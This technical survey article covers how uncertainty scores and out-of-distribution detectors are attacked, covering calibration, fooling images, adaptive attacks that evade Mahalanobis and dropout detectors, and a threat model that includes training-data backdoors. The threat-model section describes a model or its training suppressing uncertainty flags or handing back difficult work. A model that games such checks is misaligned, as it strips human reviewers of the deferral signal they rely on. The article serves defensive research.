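# Adversarial manipulation of uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detectors

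## How uncertainty flags work and who might want to falsify them

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning estimates how far to trust a model's answer. Engineers mostly want this estimate so they can decide when the machine should not act alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when braking if its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the example of a post office sorting machine that passes zip codes to a person when its readings are highly uncertain. Uncertainty measures are now used in the same way for language models, which answer in free text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical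 Practice* describes one such measure as readily usable as a safety gate in clinical work.

An uncertainty flag consists of a score, a threshold, and a rule for what happens when the score crosses the threshold. Often the rule is to abstain, which means the system withholds its answer or passes the case to a human. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags the input rather than the answer. It uses a score and a threshold to decide whether to treat an input as a kind absent from the training data, such as an off-road track for a car that learned to drive in cities. Most of these methods were developed to handle accidental errors, where nobody chooses a hard case to defeat the flag, so they may not protect against someone who gains from a wrong flag.

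### From raw scores to a flag

A classifier sorts each input into one of $K$ fixed classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, usually serves as the confidence score, which should equal the probability that the answer is right. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would flag this case, while one with a threshold of 0.6 would answer. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but makes the system abstain more often.

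Two properties of the softmax formula help an attacker. First, it uses an exponential, so tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 raises the top probability to 0.95, well past the 0.8 threshold, without changing the order of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many confident errors to the exponential's fast growth. Second, the probabilities always sum to 1 over the known classes. A digit classifier with no "none of these" option will divide the whole probability among the ten digits even when the input is a photograph of a shoe. Gal and Ghahramani therefore warn against reading softmax output as the model's confidence.

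### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues compute by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

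Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3, and so is the ECE. Now add 300 answers at 0.6 confidence, of which 180 are right. That bin has no gap, so the ECE falls to 0.075. The first 100 answers still have a gap of 0.3, and if only answers above a confidence threshold of 0.8 reach the user, they are the only ones the user sees.

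A low ECE is weak evidence that a flag works, even without an attacker. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its good answers from its bad ones. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong when the data shift. They also note that newer networks are often better calibrated than older ones, so we can no longer assume that every model has the overconfidence Guo and colleagues reported in 2017.

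The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data. This changes the model's confidence but not the class it chooses. Another approach is to reward accurate probabilities during training. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the model reports the true probability. One example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. If an answer has a true 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average score of 0.24, while stating 0.9 gives 0.33. The guarantee that honest reporting scores best covers only the scoring rule, so if training also rewards something else, such as answers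 that users like, the best probability to report may no longer be the true one.

### Where the signal comes from

The signal that takes the least computation is the maximum softmax probability, 0.67 in the example above. It needs one run of the network and no extra training. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline because, although it can be misleading on its own, it tends to be lower for errors and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers, and a detector needs only that difference.

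Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. In dropout sampling, Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time and run the input through the network $T$ times, with different units switched off each time. They take the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty, so the model counts as certain if the outputs hardly change.

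To build a deep ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, from different random starting points and average their probabilities. How much the networks disagree adds information that the average lacks. Suppose the average for a picture is 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". If every network gives 0.5, the picture itself is probably ambiguous. If some are nearly sure of a cat and others of a dog, the training data did not determine the answer, and more data might. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate ensembles as the standard for quality, though five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

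Distance in feature space ignores the probabilities. Before its last layer, a network has turned the input into a list of numbers, its features, written $f(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the average features $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class $c$, together with one matrix $\Sigma$ that records how features vary around those averages. The score of a new input is

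$$M(x)=\max_{c}\; -\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr),$$

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data seldom vary. A score near zero means familiar, and a very negative one means strange. The reason for preferring distance is geometric: an input can lie far on the cat side of the boundary between cats and dogs, so that softmax gives near certainty, and also lie far from every cat in the training data.

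A common uncertainty signal for language models is agreement between repeated answers. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and calculates the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. In the example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), that answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so the score is 0.6. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it suits models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. However, simple counting can treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by grouping the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then computes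 the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ over the groups, where $p_i$ is the share of probability in group $i$. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and about 0.67 (with natural logarithms) if they split six to four, and it grows as the meanings scatter.

One can also ask a language model to state its confidence in words or numbers in its answer, which is called verbalised confidence. This takes almost no extra work, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence. Gillis and Trappenberg call such self-reports fragile and say their calibration degrades under adversarial prompting.

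### Measuring a detector

A detector should give bad cases, such as wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs, higher uncertainty than good ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. For example, if two bad cases have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three good ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to give good cases higher uncertainty than bad ones, which an attack can cause.

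The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and a working system has to have one. In the same example, a threshold of 0.5 catches both bad cases and also flags one good case in three. That last share is the false-alarm rate. A threshold of 0.8 removes the false alarm and misses one of the bad cases. (The literature's name for false alarms, "false positives", needs care. Lee and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positives, so a false positive in their tables is a stranger that got in.)

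When bad inputs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose 100 inputs in 10,000 are bad, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 590 flags, and 495 of those are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel make a related point, warning that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. Anyone who wants to overload a human reviewer would be adding to the 495 false flags the detector already raises.

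### Finding an input that fools the flag

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to alter the model's output. The attacker replaces the input $x$ with $x+\delta$, where the size of $\delta$ may not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. Size often means the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, a change that people tend not to notice.

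Trying changes at random would take far too long, so the attacker uses the gradient, a list that gives, for every pixel, how the model's output would respond to a slight increase in brightness. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights of the network; the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the reference method:

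$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Bigl(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is about the correct label $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current picture $x^t$ and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest allowed value. The loss usually stops rising after a few tens of steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

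An attacker can turn this method against a flag by following the gradient of the detector's score instead of the gradient of the loss, as *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) explains. Let $U(x)$ be the uncertainty score. Steps against the gradient of $U$ make a strange input look familiar, and steps along it make a familiar input look strange. The detector of Lee and colleagues itself takes one small step of this kind on every input, towards higher confidence, because they found that it separates familiar inputs from strange ones more clearly.

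Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can query the system and watch how the score changes, or build the perturbation on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test of a flag than a standard attack, so surviving one is stronger evidence that the flag is robust. Even if an adaptive attack fails, a better one may exist. Only a certified bound can rule that out, by proving a limit on how far any change of a given size can move the score.

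### Two aims and four adversaries

A falsified flag can err in two directions. In false certainty, an attacker pushes the uncertainty of a bad case below the threshold, so a wrong diagnosis or a piece of malware goes through without human review. In false doubt, the attacker pushes the uncertainty of a good case above the threshold, so the system blocks or delays something it would have handled correctly. Karunanayake and colleagues make the same distinction for OOD detectors, and most research on accidental error focuses on false certainty. A cautious system that hands over cases at the slightest doubt is harder to push into false certainty but easier to push into false doubt, because a small change is enough to move a good case above the threshold.

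A threat model defines who can manipulate uncertainty estimates, in terms of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The table gives illustrative examples of the four kinds of adversary that matter here.

| Adversary | Controls | False certainty | False doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who changes the input | One image, file or prompt at a time | Alters malware until the detector accepts it as familiar | Alters an ordinary road scene so that the car hands back control |
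| Someone who changes the training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | Plants a trigger that brings high confidence | Mislabels examples so that a whole class scores as uncertain |
| The owner of the model | Weights, threshold and published scores | Inflates confidence to make a product look dependable | Lowers confidence for customers it would rather turn away |
| The model or its training process | The answers and any stated confidence | Training rewards low reported uncertainty | Training rewards handing difficult work back |

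Most of the technical literature on attacks concerns the first row, and its notion of a small change applies to that row. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, and the model will look normal on every test that lacks the trigger. The limit $\varepsilon$ does not constrain the owner, who can retrain the model, move the threshold or publish a different number. A proof that small changes to an input cannot move the score therefore does not protect a customer from the company that computes it.

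The case in the last row can arise without malice, and perhaps without intention. If training penalises a model whenever its uncertainty score is high, it favours any weights that keep the score low, whether they improve the answers or only suppress the flag. Agreement between repeated answers can't distinguish the two, because a model that gives the same false answer ten times has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. It targets arbitrary errors, which they distinguish from consistent mistakes learned from bad data and from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

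## Images of noise that networks classify with near certainty

An attacker who controls the input can create an image without starting from a real picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", which mean nothing to a person but which a network assigns to a class with near certainty. Any class the network assigns to such an image is wrong, so a working detector should flag all of them.

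The experiment used two well-known networks of the time. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images, and gets 0.94% of them wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet after training on 1.3 million examples, and its first choice is wrong 42.6% of the time.

### The evolutionary search

Nguyen and colleagues found their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population by random change and selection. The algorithm stores one image per class, the one that has so far received the network's highest confidence for that class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, alters a copy at random and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image stored there, it replaces that image. The search needs only the network's confidence scores, not its weights.

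They stored the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel has one number, or three in a colour image. The numbers start as random noise, and each initially has a 10% chance of changing at each step. That chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Evolution alters this network instead of the pixels. Because the network combines functions such as sines and bell curves, its images tend to have stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their search would do the same.

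On the digit network, images from both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% by 200 generations, although they look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the directly encoded images reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but at least 99% for 45 classes. The pattern-based images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence is 86.7% on real photographs that it classifies correctly and 33.7% on those it gets wrong. A threshold low enough to accept half of the correctly classified photographs would therefore accept the pattern-based images for more than half of the classes.

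Many of the pattern images contain features associated with their assigned class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of the water. When the researchers deleted some copies of a repeated element, confidence often fell a little, which suggests that the network was adding up local features and that their arrangement had little effect. If so, an image with many pairs of fox ears can get a higher fox score than an image with one pair.

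Averaging several networks gave limited protection. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the mean confidence of three networks with different architectures, and after 4,000 generations they had images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. This test used only the average, so it does not show whether disagreement among the networks, which a deep ensemble also provides, would have exposed the images. Disagreement might well expose images evolved against a single network. When the researchers showed such images to a second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights, the two networks agreed on the label for 64.4% of them, but both gave 99% confidence for only 6.1%.

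### Retraining with a class for fooling images

An obvious remedy is to train the network to recognize fooling images as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with pattern-based images.

For the digits, they added 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh class, trained a new network and ran the search again. They repeated this cycle, adding 1,000 new fooling images each time, until they had a fifteenth network. Each network learned to reject the old images, but the evolutionary search still found new ones. The median confidence for the new images fell to 72.52% with the fourth network but was back at 99.15% with the fifteenth, even though fooling images by then made up about a quarter of the training set.

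The remedy worked much better for ImageNet. Retraining the network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on real photographs. Retraining did not prevent fooling unless the extra class was about seven times the size of an ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. In support of this, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling class. It had learned what CPPN images look like in general, which is not the same as learning to recognise any unfamiliar image. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by following the gradient of one class's confidence, and these reached 99.99% confidence on the original network.

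### Why confidence can grow with distance

Nguyen and colleagues proposed that a network can classify noise with high confidence because the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part the training examples occupy. The same geometric idea motivates distance-based detectors. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a version of this explanation for the most common kind of network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

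A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When the pattern of on and off units in a network is fixed, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, with a single affine formula for each logit in each region.

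Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $a$. The points $ax$ move outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(ax)=a\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+c_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $c_k$ are the weights and the constant for that class in the final region. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $a$, and its softmax probability is

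$$p_{k^*}(ax)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*}e^{-\left(f_{k^*}(ax)-f_k(ax)\right)}}.$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, and Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network will hardly ever violate this condition. The theorem holds for almost any $x$. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope.

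Suppose there are two classes and the score gap between them is $0.5a-1$ at scale $a$. At $a=2$ the gap is 0 and the confidence is 0.50. The gap grows to 4 at $a=10$, where the confidence is 0.982, and to 9 at $a=20$, where it is 0.9999. Confidence rises even though scaling only moves the input further from the training data and adds no evidence about its class.

Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by a constant leaves them affine. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in this example reaches 0.9999 at $a=182$ instead of $a=20$. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold also fails, because the confidence on these inputs is above any threshold one could set. Adding an ordinary "none of these" class gives no guarantee either, because its logit is also affine and exceeds the others only in directions where its slope is the largest.

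Other classifiers do not have this problem. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Each bump fades with distance, so far from the data every score approaches zero and the softmax gives all $K$ classes nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

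$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. The authors regarded it as an important open problem to get a similar result for a class of neural networks.

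### Images have a limited range

The theorem does not directly prove anything about images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, for example, an image multiplied by 20 is no longer valid.

Hein and colleagues tested whether networks are still overconfident on images within the valid pixel range, which the proof does not cover. They multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that brought a network to 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. They then reduced every pixel value above 1 to 1, which makes the images valid again but turns them mostly white. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these images, and the share was at least 98.7% for all four datasets they tried.

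### Training on worst-case noise

The first fix from Hein and colleagues adds noise images to the training data and penalises high confidence on them. Half of these are training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half are uniformly random. Blurring both kinds gives them some of the smoothness of real images.

Plain noise turned out to be too easy, so they developed adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which penalises confidence at the worst point near each noise image. It minimises

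$$L_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{Z}\Bigl[\max_{u\,\text{near}\,Z}\;\max_{k}\,\log p_k(u)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the usual loss, averaged over the real images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. In the second term, $Z$ is a noise image and $u$ is the point within $\varepsilon$ of it where the network is most confident. Training approximates $u$ with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. The limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large because changes to a noise image don't need to be invisible.

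The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attack on the noise images ran for 200 steps at test time, five times as many as in training.

| Input | Standard training | Plain noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after an attack on confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
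| CIFAR-100 photographs (other classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.100. Training on plain noise solves the problem for unaltered noise but almost fails once an attacker adjusts the noise. ACET withstands the attack. Its AUROC for detecting attacked noise is 0.999, compared with 0.035 for the standard network, and its error rate on real images is no worse. However, ACET does not help with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images much more than noise does. An attacker can also perturb real photographs of unfamiliar things.

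Networks trained with ACET can still be highly confident on noise. ACET uses an attack to search for the point of highest confidence, and unlike a certified detector, it doesn't guarantee a limit on confidence. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test on ACET networks, the CIFAR-10 network gave more than 95% confidence to only 3.4% of the clipped images, but the network trained on house numbers did so for 50.2%. This may be because the clipped images were mostly white, and such images are rare in the noise that ACET trains on. Without clipping, a large enough scaling factor still produced 99.9% confidence, as expected from the theorem.

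### An added class that dominates far from the data

An extra class can work if its score grows faster than the others. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the additional class the logit

$$z_{K+1}(x)=w^{\top}G(x)^2+b,$$

where $G(x)$ is the list of features before the last layer, the square applies to each feature separately, and all the weights in $w$ are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features and this one grows with their squares. Suppose a single feature equals $a$, the leading ordinary class scores $0.5a$ and the extra class scores $0.01a^2$. At $a=10$ the ordinary class leads by 5 to 1. The two are level at $a=50$, and at $a=100$ the extra class leads by 100 to 50. Rashid and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, under a condition like the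 one in the earlier theorem, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost any direction. They call the method PreLoad and train the extra class on 300,000 assorted images from outside the task.

They measured the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On random noise multiplied by 10,000, standard networks accepted between 99.4% and 100%, and PreLoad accepted none on any of five datasets. Networks with an ordinary extra class were inconsistent. On CIFAR-10 they accepted 20% on average over five runs, with an error bar as large as the average, which is consistent with four runs that accepted none of the noise and one that accepted all of it. The theorem would predict this inconsistency, since nothing in training controls which class has the steepest slope far from the training data.

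The squared features matter much less for valid images. On six sets of unfamiliar images of normal brightness, a standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1% of the images, a network with an ordinary extra class 5.7% and PreLoad 6.0%. The improvement here comes from training on outside images, which both extra-class methods do. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial examples to future work, so these figures describe unfamiliar inputs that nobody has optimised against the detector. The proof does not cover fooling images, which are optimised inputs with ordinary pixel values.

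### Current image models

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the 2014 experiment on AlexNet, the later ResNet-50 and the still newer transformer ViT-B/16. Their AlexNet results were close to the originals. With the direct encoding and the original settings, the static images mostly failed against AlexNet, which reached a median confidence of 25.89%. The median was 28.67% for ResNet-50 and 95.08% for ViT-B/16, which the images fooled almost every time.

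They also introduced a simpler attack that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel, keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises, and repeats this up to 50,000 times. The median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, with no more than 4% of the image changed. The medians overstate how well the attack worked on AlexNet and ResNet-50, where the mean confidence was below 80%. For ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, so the attack worked for nearly every target class.

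Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside a network to a fixed size, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't grow towards 1 with distance as it does in the theorem. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation and was still the easiest of the three networks to fool. Fooling images can therefore exist without unlimited growth of the logits, and a repair aimed only at that growth would not remove them. The broader explanation from 2014, that a class's region is much larger than the part its training examples fill, fits ViT-B/16 better.

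Retraining again gave partial protection. Gupta and colleagues added a fooling class of 12,000 images to each network. Their own attack, allowed three times as many queries, still reached a median of at least 97% on all three networks. Retraining made a large difference only for ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. This is a weaker test of retraining than the one in 2014, because they retrained only the last layer and left the features unchanged.

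Many newer systems compare images by their features and have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, for example, scores how well an image matches a caption, and search engines and content filters can use such scores directly. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found single images, unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions, that score highly for many captions at once. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, targeted one caption at a time. They changed about 0.3% of the colour values in a white image, and for 94.1% of the ImageNet classes an open version of CLIP then ranked the intended caption first out of 1,000. The average match score was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. DINOv3, a recent model trained on images alone, ranked the target first in 85.8% of cases. But only 1.1%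 of these images worked on a CLIP model with a different patch size, and mild compression or cropping stopped most of them working.

This fragility may protect a system only until the attacker plans for it. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from real photographs and changed them as much as possible while keeping the network's original answer. In a pilot with only five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 8% on the most heavily altered ones, while the network kept the original label every time with confidence close to 1. Detectors based on the maximum softmax probability or an energy score, both computed from the logits, flagged none of the images. The ECE was close to zero because the evaluation still counted the original label as correct. When the attack took JPEG compression into account, 99% of the altered images kept their label after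 compression.

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance in feature space flagged all of the images at a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. Borji then added a small penalty on that distance to the attack's objective. The detection rate fell to zero, while at least 99% of the images kept their label and they were altered as heavily as before. A second detector, fitted on data the attack had not used, also missed all of them, so an attacker needs to know only the type of detector.

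## Dropout uncertainty as a detector of adversarial images

In the attacks on noise images, the network gives an image the same confidence score every time, and the attacker can raise that score step by step. Dropout sampling makes this harder, because a wrong answer looks certain only if the network keeps giving it when different units are switched off. In 2017 several groups proposed using dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial images, which are real images with a small perturbation that makes the network misclassify them.

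### The case for dropout and feature density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, argued that an adversarial image can be detected by its location in the space of possible images. An MNIST digit consists of 784 pixel values, and nearly all combinations of 784 values look like static. Images that look like digits occupy only a thin surface in that space, called the data manifold. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer without changing what people see, so the researchers assumed that it moves the image off the manifold into a region without training data, where a good measure of uncertainty should be high.

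They used two signals. The first measures how densely the training images of the predicted class $t$ surround the new image:

$$\hat K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t} e^{-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of those training images, $\phi$ gives the features in the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. If the network labels a perturbed image of a dog as a cat, and the image's features are far from those of the cats in the training data, the density is low.

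Density can miss an image that lands close to the training images of the wrong class. The second signal, dropout uncertainty, is meant to catch these cases. It measures how much the output probabilities $\hat y_i$ vary over $T=50$ passes:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_i\rVert^2-\Bigl\lVert\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

If every pass gives the same probabilities, $U$ is 0. If half the passes give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, $U$ is 0.5.

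The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, with four kinds of attack. The harmless images included copies with random noise of the same size as the perturbations, because a detector that flagged every altered image would be of little use. A simple classifier fitted to examples of these attacks combined the two signals. Its AUROC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the house numbers.

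One of the attacks already exposed a weakness in dropout. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. Dropout uncertainty rose in 83% of CIFAR-10 cases when Feinman and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as the label changed, but in only 4% when they let it run well beyond that point. The density signal still caught most of the images from the longer runs, but an attacker could defeat dropout by running the attack longer, without knowing anything about the detector.

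### Which kind of uncertainty should rise

Variance over passes is only one way to measure disagreement. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked which measure the manifold argument calls for. They compared the entropy of the average prediction with the mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights, which they estimate as

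$$I(x)=H\Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\Bigr]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}H[p_i],$$

where $p_i$ is the list of probabilities from pass $i$ and $H$ is the entropy. The first term is the uncertainty of the average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual passes. If every pass gives 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog", both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. If half the passes are certain of a cat and half of a dog, the first term is still 0.69 but the second is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69.

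Entropy is a poor detector because it is the same in both cases. A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy even though nobody has tampered with it. Smith and Gal showed how entropy differs from mutual information by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produces images unlike any handwriting. Blending the digits in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, produces plausible digits that lie between two classes. Entropy rose for both, but mutual information peaked only for the pixel averages. Smith and Gal also showed that the variance of the probabilities is, up to a constant, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, which may explain why the variance worked as well as it did in 2017.

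They then tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs. Against the basic iterative method, entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, so the network was usually more certain about attacked images than about natural ones. Mutual information reached 0.73 against the same attack, but only 0.56 against the single-step fast gradient method, and about 0.50 among the fast gradient attacks that changed the label.

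None of these attacks tried to reduce mutual information, but judging by the formula, an attack could do so by making the average prediction certain enough. The second term can't be negative, so mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If that average gives 0.99 to one of two classes, the entropy is 0.056 and mutual information can't be higher. This limit is consistent with the 4% result on CIFAR-10.

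Smith and Gal also found what they call holes in dropout uncertainty, which are regions far from the training data where the network is confident even though the corresponding images are nonsense. They located the holes by compressing MNIST to two dimensions and mapping the network's uncertainty over the plane. They attribute them to dropout being a crude approximation of Bayesian averaging. A Bayesian neural network averages over all settings of the weights that fit the data, while dropout covers only variations around one of them. A small ensemble of dropout networks filled some of the holes.

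*Sufficient Conditions* makes a similar comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower method that comes close to exact averaging.

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) also describes an attack that exploits the holes without using gradients. The attacker lays a grid over the two-dimensional map, queries the model's uncertainty at each point, and picks nonsense images from the points where uncertainty is low. An ensemble of dropout networks had fewer holes than either a single dropout network or an ensemble of ordinary networks.

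Attacks on dropout still succeeded with changes too small to see, so Smith and Gal did not present it as a convincing defence. They expected better approximations of Bayesian uncertainty to make networks harder to fool.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

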